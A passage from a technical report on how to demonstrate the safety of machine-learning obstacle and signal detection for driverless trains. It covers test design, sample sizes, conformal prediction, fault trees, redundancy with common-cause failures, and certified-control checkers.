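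Some hardware faults, such as a memory cell changing its value at random, are too rare to show up in a few thousand tests. Engineers can estimate their frequency from component data, as they do for other railway electronics, and add it to the measured error.

### Counting encounters instead of images

Accuracy should be measured per encounter with an obstacle, because a train receives many images of the same obstacle but needs only one confirmed report, early enough to brake. Developers usually measure it per image, as the share of test images in which the model finds the object. An encounter begins when the obstacle comes into the sensors' view and ends at the last point from which the train can still stop. If the subsystem has delivered no confirmed report by then, the encounter counts as a miss. A model that first finds people at 300 metres misses all of them at 80 km/h, because a train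 braking at 0.7 m/s² needs 353 metres to stop from that speed, even if it starts braking immediately.

Accuracy measured per image can be very different from accuracy measured per encounter. Suppose a test contains 50 encounters with an obstacle, each recorded in 200 images, and the model fails on 10% of the images. If the failures are spread evenly, the model still finds the obstacle in every encounter, but if they fill five whole encounters, it misses one obstacle in ten.

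Average precision, the most common score in image recognition, is even less suited to trains. It combines the share of objects found with the share of reports that are correct across all confidence thresholds, whereas a train runs with one threshold. It also depends on how closely the model's box around an object must match the true one. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) compared several detectors on French signals. The best detector scored 0.839 when the predicted and true boxes had to overlap by 30% and 0.325 when they had to overlap by 80%, but neither score gives the probability of missing a signal.

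Engineers can work backwards from a limit per encounter to a limit per image, but only with an assumption that fails in practice. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a camera system that warns pilots when they are about to taxi past a no-entry sign. The safety analysis allows a miss probability of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation. The software examines 12 images and confirms the sign if the model has found it in at least six. If the model misses the sign in each image independently with probability $q$, the chance of no confirmation is

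$$P(\text{miss}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, q^{\,i} (1-q)^{12-i}.$$

With $q$ = 10% this is 5 × 10⁻⁵, so Pai sets 10% as the limit per image.

Successive images of the same sign are not independent. If the cause of a miss in one image affects all twelve, the probability of missing the sign during a taxi operation is 10%, or 500 times the allowed value. Pai acknowledges this dependence and uses the formula only to set the requirement. Checking that the model meets the requirement takes real image sequences. A train builder can likewise use the score per image to guide development and count encounters for the proof.

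Recording the distance to the obstacle at the moment of detection also helps. Tagiew and Balaji list this distance among the continuous measures of obstacle detection, along with the time to arrival and the reaction time. A detector that finds all of 300 people, but finds 40 of them only within the last ten metres before the braking point, has no misses but leaves hardly any margin for those 40. For obstacles that appear suddenly, such as a person stepping onto the track 100 metres ahead, only the reaction time is a fair measure of the subsystem.

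### Specifying the test data

EPSF asks how an applicant can demonstrate that its data represent the situations the train will meet, but offers no method. The applicant can start with the scope of use and specify, for each limit in it, such as light, weather, speed and curvature, which values the test data must contain and in what proportions.

How often each operating condition occurs matters as much as which conditions are listed. Suppose a model misses 0.5% of obstacles by day and 8% at night, and 10% of encounters happen at night. The true miss probability is 1.25%. If only 2% of the test encounters were at night, the test would give about 0.65%, and the model would appear to meet a limit of 1%. According to Pai, a key requirement for defining the operational design domain is a careful description of how probable the different inputs are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design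 Domains* (2026) presents such modelling as a new approach to testing AI systems.

The test data don't need to have the same proportions as reality, as long as the applicant knows both. It can record far more night encounters than it would get by chance, calculate a miss probability $p_k$ for each condition $k$, and weight the results by the share $w_k$ of each condition in service:

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k.$$

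The share of each condition should come from a source independent of the recorded images, such as weather records, timetables and maps of the line. Shares calculated from the images would only describe the test data. $p_k$ cannot be estimated for a condition with no test encounters, so the applicant must make new recordings or remove that condition from the scope.

The specification also has to cover obstacles, including people standing, crouching and lying down, in dark coats as well as orange jackets. It should include harmless objects that look dangerous. The survey *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* notes that camera images contain no information about an object's material, which makes the risk hard to judge. An empty cardboard box may look like a concrete block, so a test without such boxes would underestimate false alarms.

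How data is collected can hide some of a model's errors. Andéol and colleagues took their images from 25 videos of French railway lines, each about 90 minutes long. They used an existing detector with a low threshold to find moments that might show a signal, then marked every visible signal by hand. This gave them 1,395 images with little effort and suited their exploratory study. But a signal that the detector missed completely could enter the data only if it appeared in the same image as something the detector had picked out. An applicant could measure misses better by starting from the infrastructure manager's list of signals and checking whether the model detected each one.

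People who label images can overlook a person in dark clothes, just as the model may. If both overlook the same person, the miss is not counted. Staged tests avoid this because the team knows where it placed the person.

### Keeping test and training data apart

If developers shuffle all their images and set some aside for testing, many test images will be nearly identical to training images taken a fraction of a second earlier. Andéol and colleagues left at least three seconds between selected images to reduce this similarity. At 80 km/h, a train covers 67 metres in that time, so the same signal can still appear in several images. Dividing the data by line is safer, because no gantry in the test set will have appeared in training.

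Measuring the model's accuracy requires recordings from enough lines. *FRSign*, a public collection from the French research institute IRT SystemX, contains more than 100,000 images of six types of French signals, about a tenth of the data acquired. According to IRT SystemX's *Validating the perception systems of the autonomous train*, all of them come from driving sessions on the same stretch over two years. The collection can be used to test how a model performs in different seasons and at different times of day, but it is of little use for testing performance on gantries elsewhere in France.

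Test data also become less reliable as evidence when a team reuses them to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a team trains 20 versions, all with a true miss probability of 1%, and gives each a test that such a model has a 5% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one version passes is 64%. The team would then submit that version in good faith. The final test therefore needs data that nobody has used to choose between versions. The assessment body could hold these data back until the model is frozen.

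### How many encounters a proof needs

If a model misses each obstacle independently with probability $p$, it gets through $n$ encounters without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss probability is below $p$, the applicant needs enough encounters to make this chance at most 5%:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last column of the table uses the earlier example of a fleet of 100 trains that together meet 50 obstacles a year.

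| Miss probability to show | Encounters needed, with no misses | Time for the example fleet to meet them |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 years |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | About 30 million | 600,000 years |

Any miss raises the number of encounters needed. To show a miss rate below 1%, the applicant needs 473 encounters if one is a miss and 628 if two are. The applicant must fix the number before testing, because a team that keeps adding encounters until the result meets the target will eventually pass by luck.

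A model that just meets its target will nearly always fail such a test. A model with a true miss probability of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 encounters without a miss. At 0.1%, the chance is 74%. Builders therefore need a model several times better than the target, or a much longer test that allows some misses.

Each claim needs its own set of encounters. To show 1% for each of people, animals, trees, rocks and smoke, the applicant needs five sets of 299 encounters, or 1,495 in total. Showing 1% for each of the 4,096 micro domains in the earlier example would take more than 1.2 million.

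Staged encounters are feasible for a target of 1%. A team that places dummies on a closed track and manages 20 runs a day would need about three weeks for one set of 299 runs. But runs past the same dummy at the same spot would hardly count as independent, so the team has to vary the place, clothing, posture and weather, and it cannot schedule the weather. For a target of 0.01%, the same team would need more than four years, working every day.

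Accuracy is easier to measure for signals, because a train may pass dozens of them in an hour and the control equipment records what each one displayed. The difficulty is variety, because a train that runs up and down a line with 400 signals for a year passes the same 400 signals a huge number of times. This is good evidence of the model's accuracy on that line and weaker evidence for any other.

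### Why 10,000 images may be only 50 tests

A test report might state that a model detected the obstacle in all 10,000 images. If the images were independent, this would show with 95% confidence that the miss probability per image is below 0.03%. If the images came from 50 encounters, the result would show only that the miss probability per encounter is below 5.8%, an upper limit almost 200 times as high.

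Survey statisticians have a formula for the cases in between. With $m$ images per encounter and a correlation $\rho$ between the results of images from the same encounter, $N$ images are worth

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For 10,000 images in groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1 leaves 478, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves about 100. If the images in each group always succeed or fail together, 50 remain. Even then, the result is a score per image, which does not tell the applicant whether the report came in time.

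The 50 encounters may depend on one another. If they all took place on the same sunny day with the same two volunteers, the test covers only one kind of weather and two people.

### How good published detectors are

In *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?*, Alecu, Bonnin and colleagues (2022) compared safety objectives with the performance of learned models, using one railway example and one car example. They found that the models then performed far below what the objectives required. They also examined ways to reduce the errors: combining different models, monitoring, allowing a model to return no answer, conformal prediction, and using several images taken in succession. In 2023, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded from published reports that a neural network or conventional image processing, used alone, would miss at least 2% of obstacles.

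Recent figures for railways are scarce and hard to compare. *Smart Railway Obstruction Detection System using IoT and Computer Vision* (2026) reports a detection rate of 95% in field tests of a small trackside prototype that combines a motion sensor and an ultrasonic sensor with image recognition. Its comparison of other systems includes an average precision of 89.5%, an accuracy of 96.03% for objects, and a figure of 92% by day and 99% by night for a system that detects only elephants. Developers measured these results on their own data and in different units, so we cannot tell from them whether the field has advanced since 2022. If the prototype's detection rate means that it has a 5% probability of missing each obstacle, that would be five times the 1% that the German safe.trAIn project allows.

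The best current models from large manufacturers may do much better, but outsiders cannot tell without published tests. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train builder Alstom write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the railway industry currently applies AI only where safety does not depend on it, which they attribute to strict standards and regulations. Service records therefore cannot yet make up for the missing tests.

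A good system in good conditions appears able to achieve a miss probability of 1% per obstacle, and a few hundred well-chosen encounters are enough to demonstrate it. No single model comes close to a miss probability of 10⁻⁷ per obstacle, and no test could prove that a model had achieved it.

### What simulation can add

Simulation lets engineers create encounters that would be dangerous or slow to stage, such as a child falling onto the track in sleet. They can also repeat one scene with small changes, for example by moving the sun a few degrees at a time until the model fails. This finds weaknesses quickly, and developers can use each failure to decide what data to record next.

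Using simulation to prove a low miss probability is harder, because a model may detect a simulated person and miss a real one in the same situation. For matching scenes,

$$P(\text{real miss}) \le P(\text{simulated miss}) + P(\text{simulated detection and real miss}).$$

Millions of simulated runs can make the first term on the right very small. To estimate the second, engineers have to recreate real encounters in the simulator and compare the outcomes. If 299 pairs show no case in which only the real test failed, the second term is below 1% with 95% confidence. Engineers then cannot show that the total is much below 1%, however many simulated runs they add. To show a lower total, they would need other reasons to trust the simulator, such as a proven physical model of how a laser beam reflects from wet clothing.

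Simulation is also useful for studying how perception errors affect a train. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes a simulated AI-based train in a shunting yard, with 500 runs for each combination of two protective measures. One measure rejects any signal that the model reports where the map shows none. It removed the effect of these false detections, but dangerous situations remained likely because the train could still run past a signal that the model had missed. The runs were enough to reveal this problem but would not be enough to prove safety, since even 500 runs without a dangerous event would only show that the probability of one is below 0.6% per run.

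### Conformal prediction for railway signals

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a finished model's output so that the result contains the truth with a chosen probability. Andéol and colleagues, including researchers from the French railway company SNCF and the signalling supplier Thales, applied it to the boxes that a detector draws around signals. A later program has to read the signal's colour from the area inside the box, so a box that cuts off one lamp could cause a misreading.

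The researchers used 300 images to choose a detector, 700 for calibration and 395 for the test. On the calibration images, they measured how far each predicted box fell short of the true one on each of its four sides. To reach 90% for the whole box, they set the margin on each side at the 97.5th percentile of these shortfalls, which allows an error rate of 2.5% per side and therefore at most 10% overall. In the test, only 10.6% of the original boxes completely covered the signal. With a fixed margin in pixels, 92.1% did, and with a margin proportional to the size of the box, 89.4% did.

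The method can be used without knowing the model's internals or assuming what form the errors take, which makes it attractive for a safety case. However, the proportional margin more than doubled the area of the boxes. On a gantry with several signals side by side, a larger box is more likely to include a lamp meant for another track.

A more serious limit, which the researchers acknowledge, is that the guarantee covers only the signals that the detector has found. If a detector overlooks 20% of signals and its boxes cover 90% of the others, only 72% of all signals are inside a box. The guarantee also holds only on average over all conditions. If a tenth of the images were taken at night, 90% overall could mean 95% by day and 45% at night. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images and the images in service are interchangeable, which successive video frames are not.

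The method still needs data. With four sides, an error rate of $\alpha$ requires at least $4/\alpha - 1$ calibration boxes. With fewer, the sorted list is too short to contain the required margin. An error rate of 10% therefore requires at least 39 boxes, and 0.01% requires at least 39,999. In *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection*, Andéol and Masséna (2025) observe that many conformal methods cover only part of object detection, usually the position of the box and sometimes its class. They apply a more comprehensive framework to railway signals.

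### The Bremen test

Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test that uses the network's internal structure. They treat the network as a function $\Lambda$ that turns an image into a number, where 1 means "obstacle present". Two images with the value 1 belong to the same equivalence class if one can be changed gradually into the other while the value stays at 1. The images in which the network reports an obstacle therefore form $\ell$ separate regions, surrounded by images that it reports as clear.

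The danger is a further set of images that show real obstacles but lie on none of the islands. To look for it, the testers draw random obstacle images from a large database until every known class has come up at least once. Mathematicians know this as the coupon collector's problem, after the question of how many packets someone must buy to complete a collection. If class $i$ comes up with probability $p_i$, the expected number of draws is

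$$E(X) = \int_0^\infty \Big(1 - \prod_{i=1}^{\ell} \big(1 - e^{-p_i x}\big)\Big)\,dx.$$

The testers then suppose that a hidden set with probability $p_u$ exists. They calculate how many draws are needed to hit all the known classes and the hidden set with high probability, and continue drawing until they reach that number. If no missed obstacle turns up, they conclude with the corresponding confidence that no hidden set of that size exists.

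With 50 equally likely classes, it takes about 225 draws on average to see them all. But finding a hidden set with a probability of 0.01% takes 29,956 draws for 95% confidence, the same number as in the simple test without classes, because the chance of never drawing from a hidden set with probability $p_u$ in $n$ draws is $(1-p_u)^n$ however the other images are grouped. The test that Gleirscher and colleagues propose therefore also needs too many samples when error probabilities are small, which is their reason for rejecting simple random sampling. They cite an estimate that simple random sampling would need 10¹³ images for an error probability of 10⁻¹².

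The classes do add a measure of coverage. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) develop the test further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* and argue that engineers need such knowledge of the network's interior to show that the tests have covered it comprehensively. If 5,000 random images never reach one of the islands, engineers know they have not tested one of the network's kinds of recognition, a gap the simple test would not reveal.

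The test depends on strong assumptions. The database must contain all kinds of obstacles in realistic proportions, and the draws must be independent, so a million frames from a few hundred encounters would not meet the requirement. The testers must also be able to calculate the classes, which they do by replacing some of the network's steps with smooth approximations. The 2023 paper by Gleirscher and colleagues describes the procedure but does not apply it to a trained network. Their later calculation of the hazard rate uses miss probabilities from other published work.

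### Objections to statistical proof

One objection is that statistical guarantees fail even under ideal conditions. In a 2021 competition, student teams from 18 universities had to sort points on a plane into red and green, representing stop and proceed signals, and prove that the rate of dangerous errors would be below one in a thousand. This problem was far simpler than any railway scene. All the labels were correct, the points were independent, training and service data came from the same source, and a boundary existed that separated the two colours perfectly. None of the 32 entries contained a theoretical argument that reached the target. In more than half of them, the model did worse on new data than its team had predicted. Few came close to the target in practice, and some of those did so only by classifying so many green points as red that trains would have stopped constantly.

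The competition mainly shows how easily people underestimate the difficulty. Proving a target error rate of one in a thousand takes 2,995 new data points, even if the test finds no errors, so a team with only a thousand could not have proved it by testing alone. On a real line, engineers would also have to establish everything the organisers guaranteed.

Another objection is that general bounds on a model's error shrink only with the square root of the number of examples, so a margin ten times smaller takes a hundred times as much data. Pai uses such a bound for the aircraft system and obtains 26,393 independent images for a margin of 1.2 percentage points per image. The objection is weaker if the model is frozen and makes no errors on new data, because the square-root rule is a worst case that also has to cover models with a high error rate. The required number then grows only in proportion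 to $1/p$, where $p$ is the error rate to be shown. Showing 0.01% with 95% confidence takes 29,956 encounters, compared with about 150 million under the general bound. For 10⁻⁷, even the smaller number is more than can feasibly be collected.

Engineers therefore cannot show that a network meets the strictest targets by collecting more data alone. Other safety fields have needed less data because their engineers agreed on models of how errors arise. For data transmission, they use a simple model of randomly corrupted bits, and standards specify when it applies. Learned perception has no such agreed model yet. A useful one might start from the fact that a person takes up more of the image as the train approaches. If engineers could show that a network never does worse on a nearer person in otherwise equal conditions, every successful test at 400 metres would also count at 300 and 200 metres.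 They would have to verify this carefully, because a network trained mostly on distant people might fail to recognise someone who fills half the image.

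## Combining the model's accuracy with the rest of the system

Developers of AI models typically aim for an accuracy of 80% to 99%, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, and railway hazard rates allow far fewer errors. The applicant has to show that when the model fails, something else in the system almost always finds the obstacle or stops the train, because testing the model for longer cannot close the gap. Thomas and Conrad expect careful development to bring a single learned component to "basic integrity", the grade below safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1), or perhaps to SIL 1 itself. They think the system's architecture has to provide the rest of the integrity that most safety-critical functions need.

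### A fault tree for a missed obstacle

Engineers can use a fault tree to combine the model's miss probability with the failure probabilities of the rest of the system. They start with one dangerous event and work down to its causes. They multiply the probabilities of causes that must occur together, which is correct only if those causes are independent. If any one cause is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

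Gleirscher and colleagues drew such a tree for driverless freight trains running at up to 120 km/h, with a missed obstacle as the top event. The detection module has two channels, each with its own camera, processor board, power supply and wiring. One channel uses a neural network, and the other uses conventional image processing or a network with different training. A voter, a small conventional program, compares their results. It reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does, and if the channels give different distances, it passes on the shorter one. If the channels disagree for long, it also reports a fault.

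The module can therefore miss an obstacle because both channels fail to report it, or because the voter loses a report that it received. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the miss probabilities of the two channels and $v$ the probability that the voter wrongly reports a clear track. If the channels are independent,

$$P(\text{module misses}) \approx p_1\,p_2 + v.$$

The accuracy measurement enters the calculation through $p_1$, which is mostly the learned model's miss probability, with a small addition for failures of the channel's camera and its link to the voter. The researchers assume that the conventional software is built to SIL 4 and has no dangerous design faults, so $v$ covers only random hardware faults. Under this assumption, they find that sensor and voter faults hardly affect the result. Peleska and colleagues, who repeat the analysis, add that communication faults are orders of magnitude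 rarer than perception faults.

A part that both channels share needs much more care than a part of one channel. Suppose a circuit board fails silently once in 100,000 hours and staff test it once a day. A failure goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, so the board is out of order with a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ when an obstacle appears. In one channel with a 4% miss probability, this adds about 0.012 percentage points. If the same board runs the voter, its failure probability is not multiplied by that of a second channel. With two obstacles a day, the hazard rate from this board alone is 10⁻⁵ per hour, a hundred times the researchers' target. Peleska and colleagues point out that adding more modules does not make the voter safer, and suggest duplicating the voter as well.

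### Three modules with two channels each

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4% of obstacles. If the misses are independent, one module misses 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, or 0.16%. At their assumed rate of two demands a day, the hazard rate of a train with one module is

$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-4} \text{ per hour},$$

which is more than a thousand times their target of 10⁻⁷. The paper prints about 6 × 10⁻⁵ at this point, which does not follow from its own inputs. Peleska and colleagues print the correct figure. The slip does not affect the final result, because the researchers calculate it from the 0.0016.

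An assessor would also have to ask about the paper's range for one module, whose channels each miss between 2% and 10%. The paper gives 0.16% to 0.5% for the module and the later report gives 0.01% to 0.5%, but multiplying the channel figures gives 0.04% to 1%.

To reach the target, the researchers combine three modules. The train brakes as soon as the three no longer agree, so any one of them can stop it, and it hits an obstacle only if all three miss:

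$$\frac{2}{24} \times 0.0016^3 \approx 3.4 \times 10^{-10} \text{ per hour}.$$

This is almost 300 times better than the target. Two modules would give 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the permitted rate. The researchers conclude that engineers could already certify camera-only obstacle detection for slow freight trains.

The design has a low miss rate but causes more needless stops, because a false alarm in any of the six channels brakes the train. If each channel raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours and these alarms are independent, the train stops needlessly every 167 hours on average. The example fleet of 100 trains would make 3,000 needless stops a year, compared with 500 if each train had a single channel.

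Peleska and colleagues therefore consider braking only when two of the three modules report an obstacle. The train would then fail to brake whenever two modules miss an obstacle, which has a probability of about 3 × 0.0016². The hazard rate would be 6.4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than six times the target. Each channel would have to miss no more than about 2.5% of obstacles for this rule to meet the target, and the researchers say the channels would first have to improve.

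### When the modules miss the same obstacle

All these results depend on multiplying probabilities. Suppose instead that in a fraction $\beta$ of the encounters that one module misses, the other two miss the obstacle as well, for the same reason. With $\lambda$ demands per hour and a miss probability $q$ for each module, the hazard rate becomes

$$h = \lambda\,\big[\,\beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^3\,\big].$$

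| Share of misses common to all three modules ($\beta$) | Hazard rate per hour | Compared with the target of 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 times |
| 0.01% | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.14 times |
| 0.075% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | Equal |
| 1% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 13 times |
| 10% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 133 times |
| 100% | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,333 times |

Once $\beta$ passes about 0.075%, or one miss in 1,333, the common misses alone exceed the target. For redundant hardware, where the copies sit in separate boxes and fail mostly through wear, engineers commonly assume that a few per cent of failures have a common cause.

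Perception channels have more in common than circuit boards do, because they all look at the same scene. *General Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several agents pool what they perceive, notes that identical models with similar viewpoints can all miss the same hidden object, and that cooperation does not help against a shared blind spot. Six cameras behind one windscreen have almost the same viewpoint, so a signal post that hides a child from one of them probably hides the child from all six.

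The channels can also fail together even when they share no parts, code or training data, because some obstacles are harder to detect than others. Suppose that 1% of encounters are very difficult, such as a person in dark clothes in drizzle, and that every channel misses 90% of these. In all other encounters each channel misses 3.1%, so its overall miss probability is still 4%. Suppose also that the channels fail independently within each kind of encounter. All six then miss a difficult obstacle with a probability of 0.9⁶, or 53%. The three modules together miss about 0.5% of all obstacles, and the hazard rate is 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 4,000 times the target. An applicant who knew only the 4% for each channel and assumed independence would have calculated 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

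The less often obstacles appear, the more dependence an applicant can accept. The limit of 0.075% applies at two demands a day. It rises to about 0.6% at one demand in 100 hours, and to about 62% at one in 10,000 hours, because at that rate a single module almost meets the target on its own. The German safe.trAIn project's target of one miss per hundred obstacles would also allow some common misses. Two channels that each miss 4% could share about 23% of their misses and still miss less than 1% together. An applicant can check the combined miss rate without assuming independence by testing the pair as a single unit in a few hundred encounters.

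At two demands a day, the same direct approach is impractical. To show with 95% confidence that $\beta$ is below 0.075%, engineers would need about 4,000 encounters that one module misses, none of them missed by the other two. A module that misses one obstacle in 625 would need 2.5 million encounters to produce that many misses, the same number needed to test the complete system against its target. So although redundancy lowers the number of accidents, it reduces the number of tests only if the applicant can justify independence in some other way.

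### Testing for independence

Gleirscher and colleagues argue for independence in three steps. First, they rely on the separate hardware to deal with random faults. Second, they accept that fog, snow or a sandstorm can spoil all the camera images at once, but expect at least one channel to detect the problem because its images turn into noise or stop changing. The train then makes an emergency stop. Third, the two perception programs might still evaluate images in a similar way, so they propose a statistical test for this.

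The test uses an explanation technique that identifies which pixels of an image were essential for a program's answer. Engineers run both channels on the same sequence of images and record each channel's essential pixels as a grid of ones and zeros. They then use the standard $\chi^2$ test to check whether the two channels' grids are statistically related. If the test indicates a relation, they retrain the network with other data or change its structure. If it does not, the researchers conclude that the channels' misses are also independent and multiply their probabilities.

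This test can reveal a shared weakness. If both channels recognise a car mainly by its headlights, the grids will show this, and the engineers will know that both may miss a car whose lights are off. But two channels with different grids can still miss the same person. One might rely on the person's head and the other on the legs, and both could fail when drizzle lowers the contrast of the whole figure. The test may also raise an alarm about two good detectors, since both should depend on the pixels that show the person, wherever the person is in the image.

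Comparing the misses themselves would be a more direct test, but it is too weak for such a strict target. Suppose two channels each miss 400 of 10,000 independent encounters. If their misses are independent, the expected number of encounters that both miss is 16. At the usual 5% level, the $\chi^2$ test indicates a relation only from 24 common misses. With 23, the channels would pass, although they share seven more misses than expected by chance. If the other four channels also missed those seven obstacles, the common miss probability would be 7 in 10,000, whereas the target allows 1.2 in a million.

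Under EN 50129, the European standard for safety-related railway electronics, applicants may use redundancy to argue for safety only against random hardware faults, which affect one copy at a time. A gap in what a network has learned is more like a design fault, which is present in every copy, even though the gap's effects look random from outside. Gleirscher and colleagues therefore conclude that nobody can certify their detector under the current railway standards alone. They turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, which accepts failures that remain after imperfect training as part of the failure model. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard on functions that are inadequate even when nothing is broken.

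This caveat also affects the part of the calculation where the researchers apply a rule from EN 50129. They conclude that the train does not need to detect simultaneous failure of all three modules, because each module fails less than 2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. If the standard's redundancy arguments do not extend to learned models, an applicant needs another reason for leaving out this detection. The applicant would also have to persuade its assessment body to accept the American standard, which was not written for European railways.

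### Different sensors and conventional software

The most convincing way to make the channels miss the same object less often is to base them on different physical principles. Darkness affects the sensors very differently, because a camera needs light and contrast, a laser scanner emits its own light, and a heat-sensing camera needs only a person who is warmer than the background. Gleirscher and colleagues recommend adding radar and lidar to their cameras to lower the hazard rate further.

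*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a classification of faults in cameras, lidar and radar, warns that redundancy may not be enough when several sensors deteriorate together. Programs that merge sensor data often assume that the deteriorations are independent and that the measurements agree with one another. Calibration faults are especially difficult because each sensor appears to work normally while its measurements are in the wrong place. On a train, an error of 0.3 degrees in a sensor's direction shifts the measured position of a person 300 metres ahead by 1.6 metres, so the software may place someone who is on the track beside it. The classification also covers faults that combine outside disturbances with wear inside the sensor, which detectors designed for single faults can miss.

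The structure of the fault tree depends on how the builder merges the sensor data. If each sensor has its own model and a voter compares their outputs, the tree has separate branches, and the applicant can measure each one. Many developers instead feed all the raw data into one large network. This often improves perception because a weak trace in the camera image and a few laser reflections can together reveal a person. But the network is a single box in the tree, so although its miss probability may be lower, the applicant has no second probability to multiply it by.

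A sensor beside the line also adds a different viewpoint. CLEARSY, a French company that develops railway safety systems, describes a radar that scans a section of track, compares the result with a reference image and signals to approaching trains whether the section is clear. According to CLEARSY, trains receive this information early enough to adjust their speed. Such a radar could detect a car on a level crossing behind a curve, where the train's own sensors cannot pick it up. It suits known danger spots, since an operator is unlikely to install radars along hundreds of kilometres of open line.

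The conventional image-processing channel that Gleirscher and colleagues recommend would not be trained, so it could not inherit gaps from training data. Its developers could also say what it looks for. However, a safe.trAIn (2025) presentation assumes that only machine learning can currently detect obstacles in open surroundings. The Japanese heat-sensing detector for level crossings does not use machine learning, but its background subtraction needs a fixed camera.

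The disagreement matters because a poor second channel contributes little. If the conventional channel misses half of all obstacles and the network misses 4%, a module combining them misses 2%. Three such modules have a hazard rate of 6.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly seven times the target, even if all six channels are independent. A weak conventional channel would still be worth having if it reliably detected one class of obstacle that networks tend to miss, such as large objects of unfamiliar shape. The applicant would have to measure the channel's performance on those objects.

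### Checking a sign that the model has found

Another approach uses one learned model for perception and simple software to check its answers. In a version called certified control, the model must also supply evidence for each answer, known as a certificate. The software only examines this evidence, so it can be small enough to verify with established methods. A conventional monitor is nearly as complicated as the system it monitors because it has to interpret the surroundings itself.

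*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) tried this on three German shunting signs. All three show two half-circles and differ only in the angle of these shapes, which is horizontal for stop and diagonal or vertical for the two signs that permit the train to pass. A neural network finds a sign in the image and sends the checker the image, the type of sign and a box around it. The checker crops the image to the box, converts it to greyscale and traces the outlines. It accepts the answer if it finds two separate shapes of similar size and direction whose angle matches the reported sign.

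The researchers made 28,283 test images, containing 43,638 signs, by pasting altered pictures of signs onto photographs taken from trains. They ran three sizes of the same kind of network on these images.

| | Without the checker | With the checker |
|---|---|---|
| False detections, all three networks | 14,086 | 5 |
| Correct detections, all three networks | 75,032 | 65,005 |
| Signs missed by the best network | 39% | 48% |

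The checker removed nearly all the false detections and took only about 0.7 milliseconds per check, but it also rejected about 10,000 correct detections. How serious that loss is depends on the sign, though Roßbach and Leuschel describe it as minor. The train waits if the checker rejects a genuine permission to pass, but it may run past a genuine stop sign that the checker rejects.

The checker has nothing to examine when the network misses a sign. The researchers acknowledge this and rely on other measures against such misses, such as systematic test generation. They had not yet verified their prototype, and generated images cannot show how well the checker would work on a dirty or bent sign. The method works only for objects whose shape can be defined, such as two half-circles, and not for people.

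Lefebvre Renard and colleagues describe another kind of certificate, a proven margin by which the image can be disturbed without changing the network's output. If the margin is too small, the system can switch to a fallback. But a network that has missed a person may still report a clear track with a large margin.

### Adding a map

A map can help catch a signal that the model has missed, which a checker cannot do. If the map shows a signal 200 metres ahead and the model has not reported one, the train can stop, so the missed signal causes a delay instead of an accident. Thomas and Conrad list such comparisons with maps, satellite positioning and the distance measured at the wheels among the architectural options. The train has to know its position accurately enough to make the comparison, and temporary signals at a work site may not be on the map.

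The shunting-yard simulation in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* combined such a map with the sign checker. It gave a real network photographs that matched the train's position, and a mathematical model of the yard tracked whether the train got into danger.

| Protection | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6 |
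| Checker only | 63.2% | 221 |
| Map only | 82.8% | 248 |
| Map and checker, with stop signals exempt from the check | 80.4% | 247 |
| Map and checker | 63.0% | 217 |

The unprotected train had no dangerous runs because it hardly moved. Its network detected stop signals that did not exist, and the train halted at the first one. With the map alone, the train travelled much further, but 17% of the runs became dangerous.

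Adding the checker to the map made the results clearly worse. The researchers traced some of the dangerous runs to signals that first permitted the train to pass and then changed back to stop. The network detected the change, but the checker wrongly rejected the detection. The map no longer provided protection because the train had already found the signal expected there. Exempting stop signals from the check reversed most of the decline in results.

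An applicant can conclude from this experiment that a checker should be able to veto only reports that allow the train to continue, so that its mistakes lead to needless stops. The applicant also has to calculate or simulate the whole arrangement. The checker looked like a clear improvement on its own test images, and an engineer who simply added it to the fault tree as another barrier would have wrongly predicted a safer train.

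### Making the model prove that the track is free

A checker can cover missed obstacles if the model has to propose a free path and supply evidence for it, instead of reporting obstacles. If the model does not do this, or the checker rejects the evidence, the train treats the track as occupied and brakes.

CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) describes a trial of this idea for the International Union of Railways (UIC). A neural network proposes the path of the track in a camera image, and an independent safety controller checks whether the path fits the geometry of a real track, including its gauge, curvature and parallel rails. *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* describes the trial as ongoing work and says the developers build the controller with the B method, a mathematical technique for proving that a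 program matches its specification. Engineers have used the B method for railway software for more than 25 years. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) says that work at MIT inspired the approach and announces a UIC recommendation on it.

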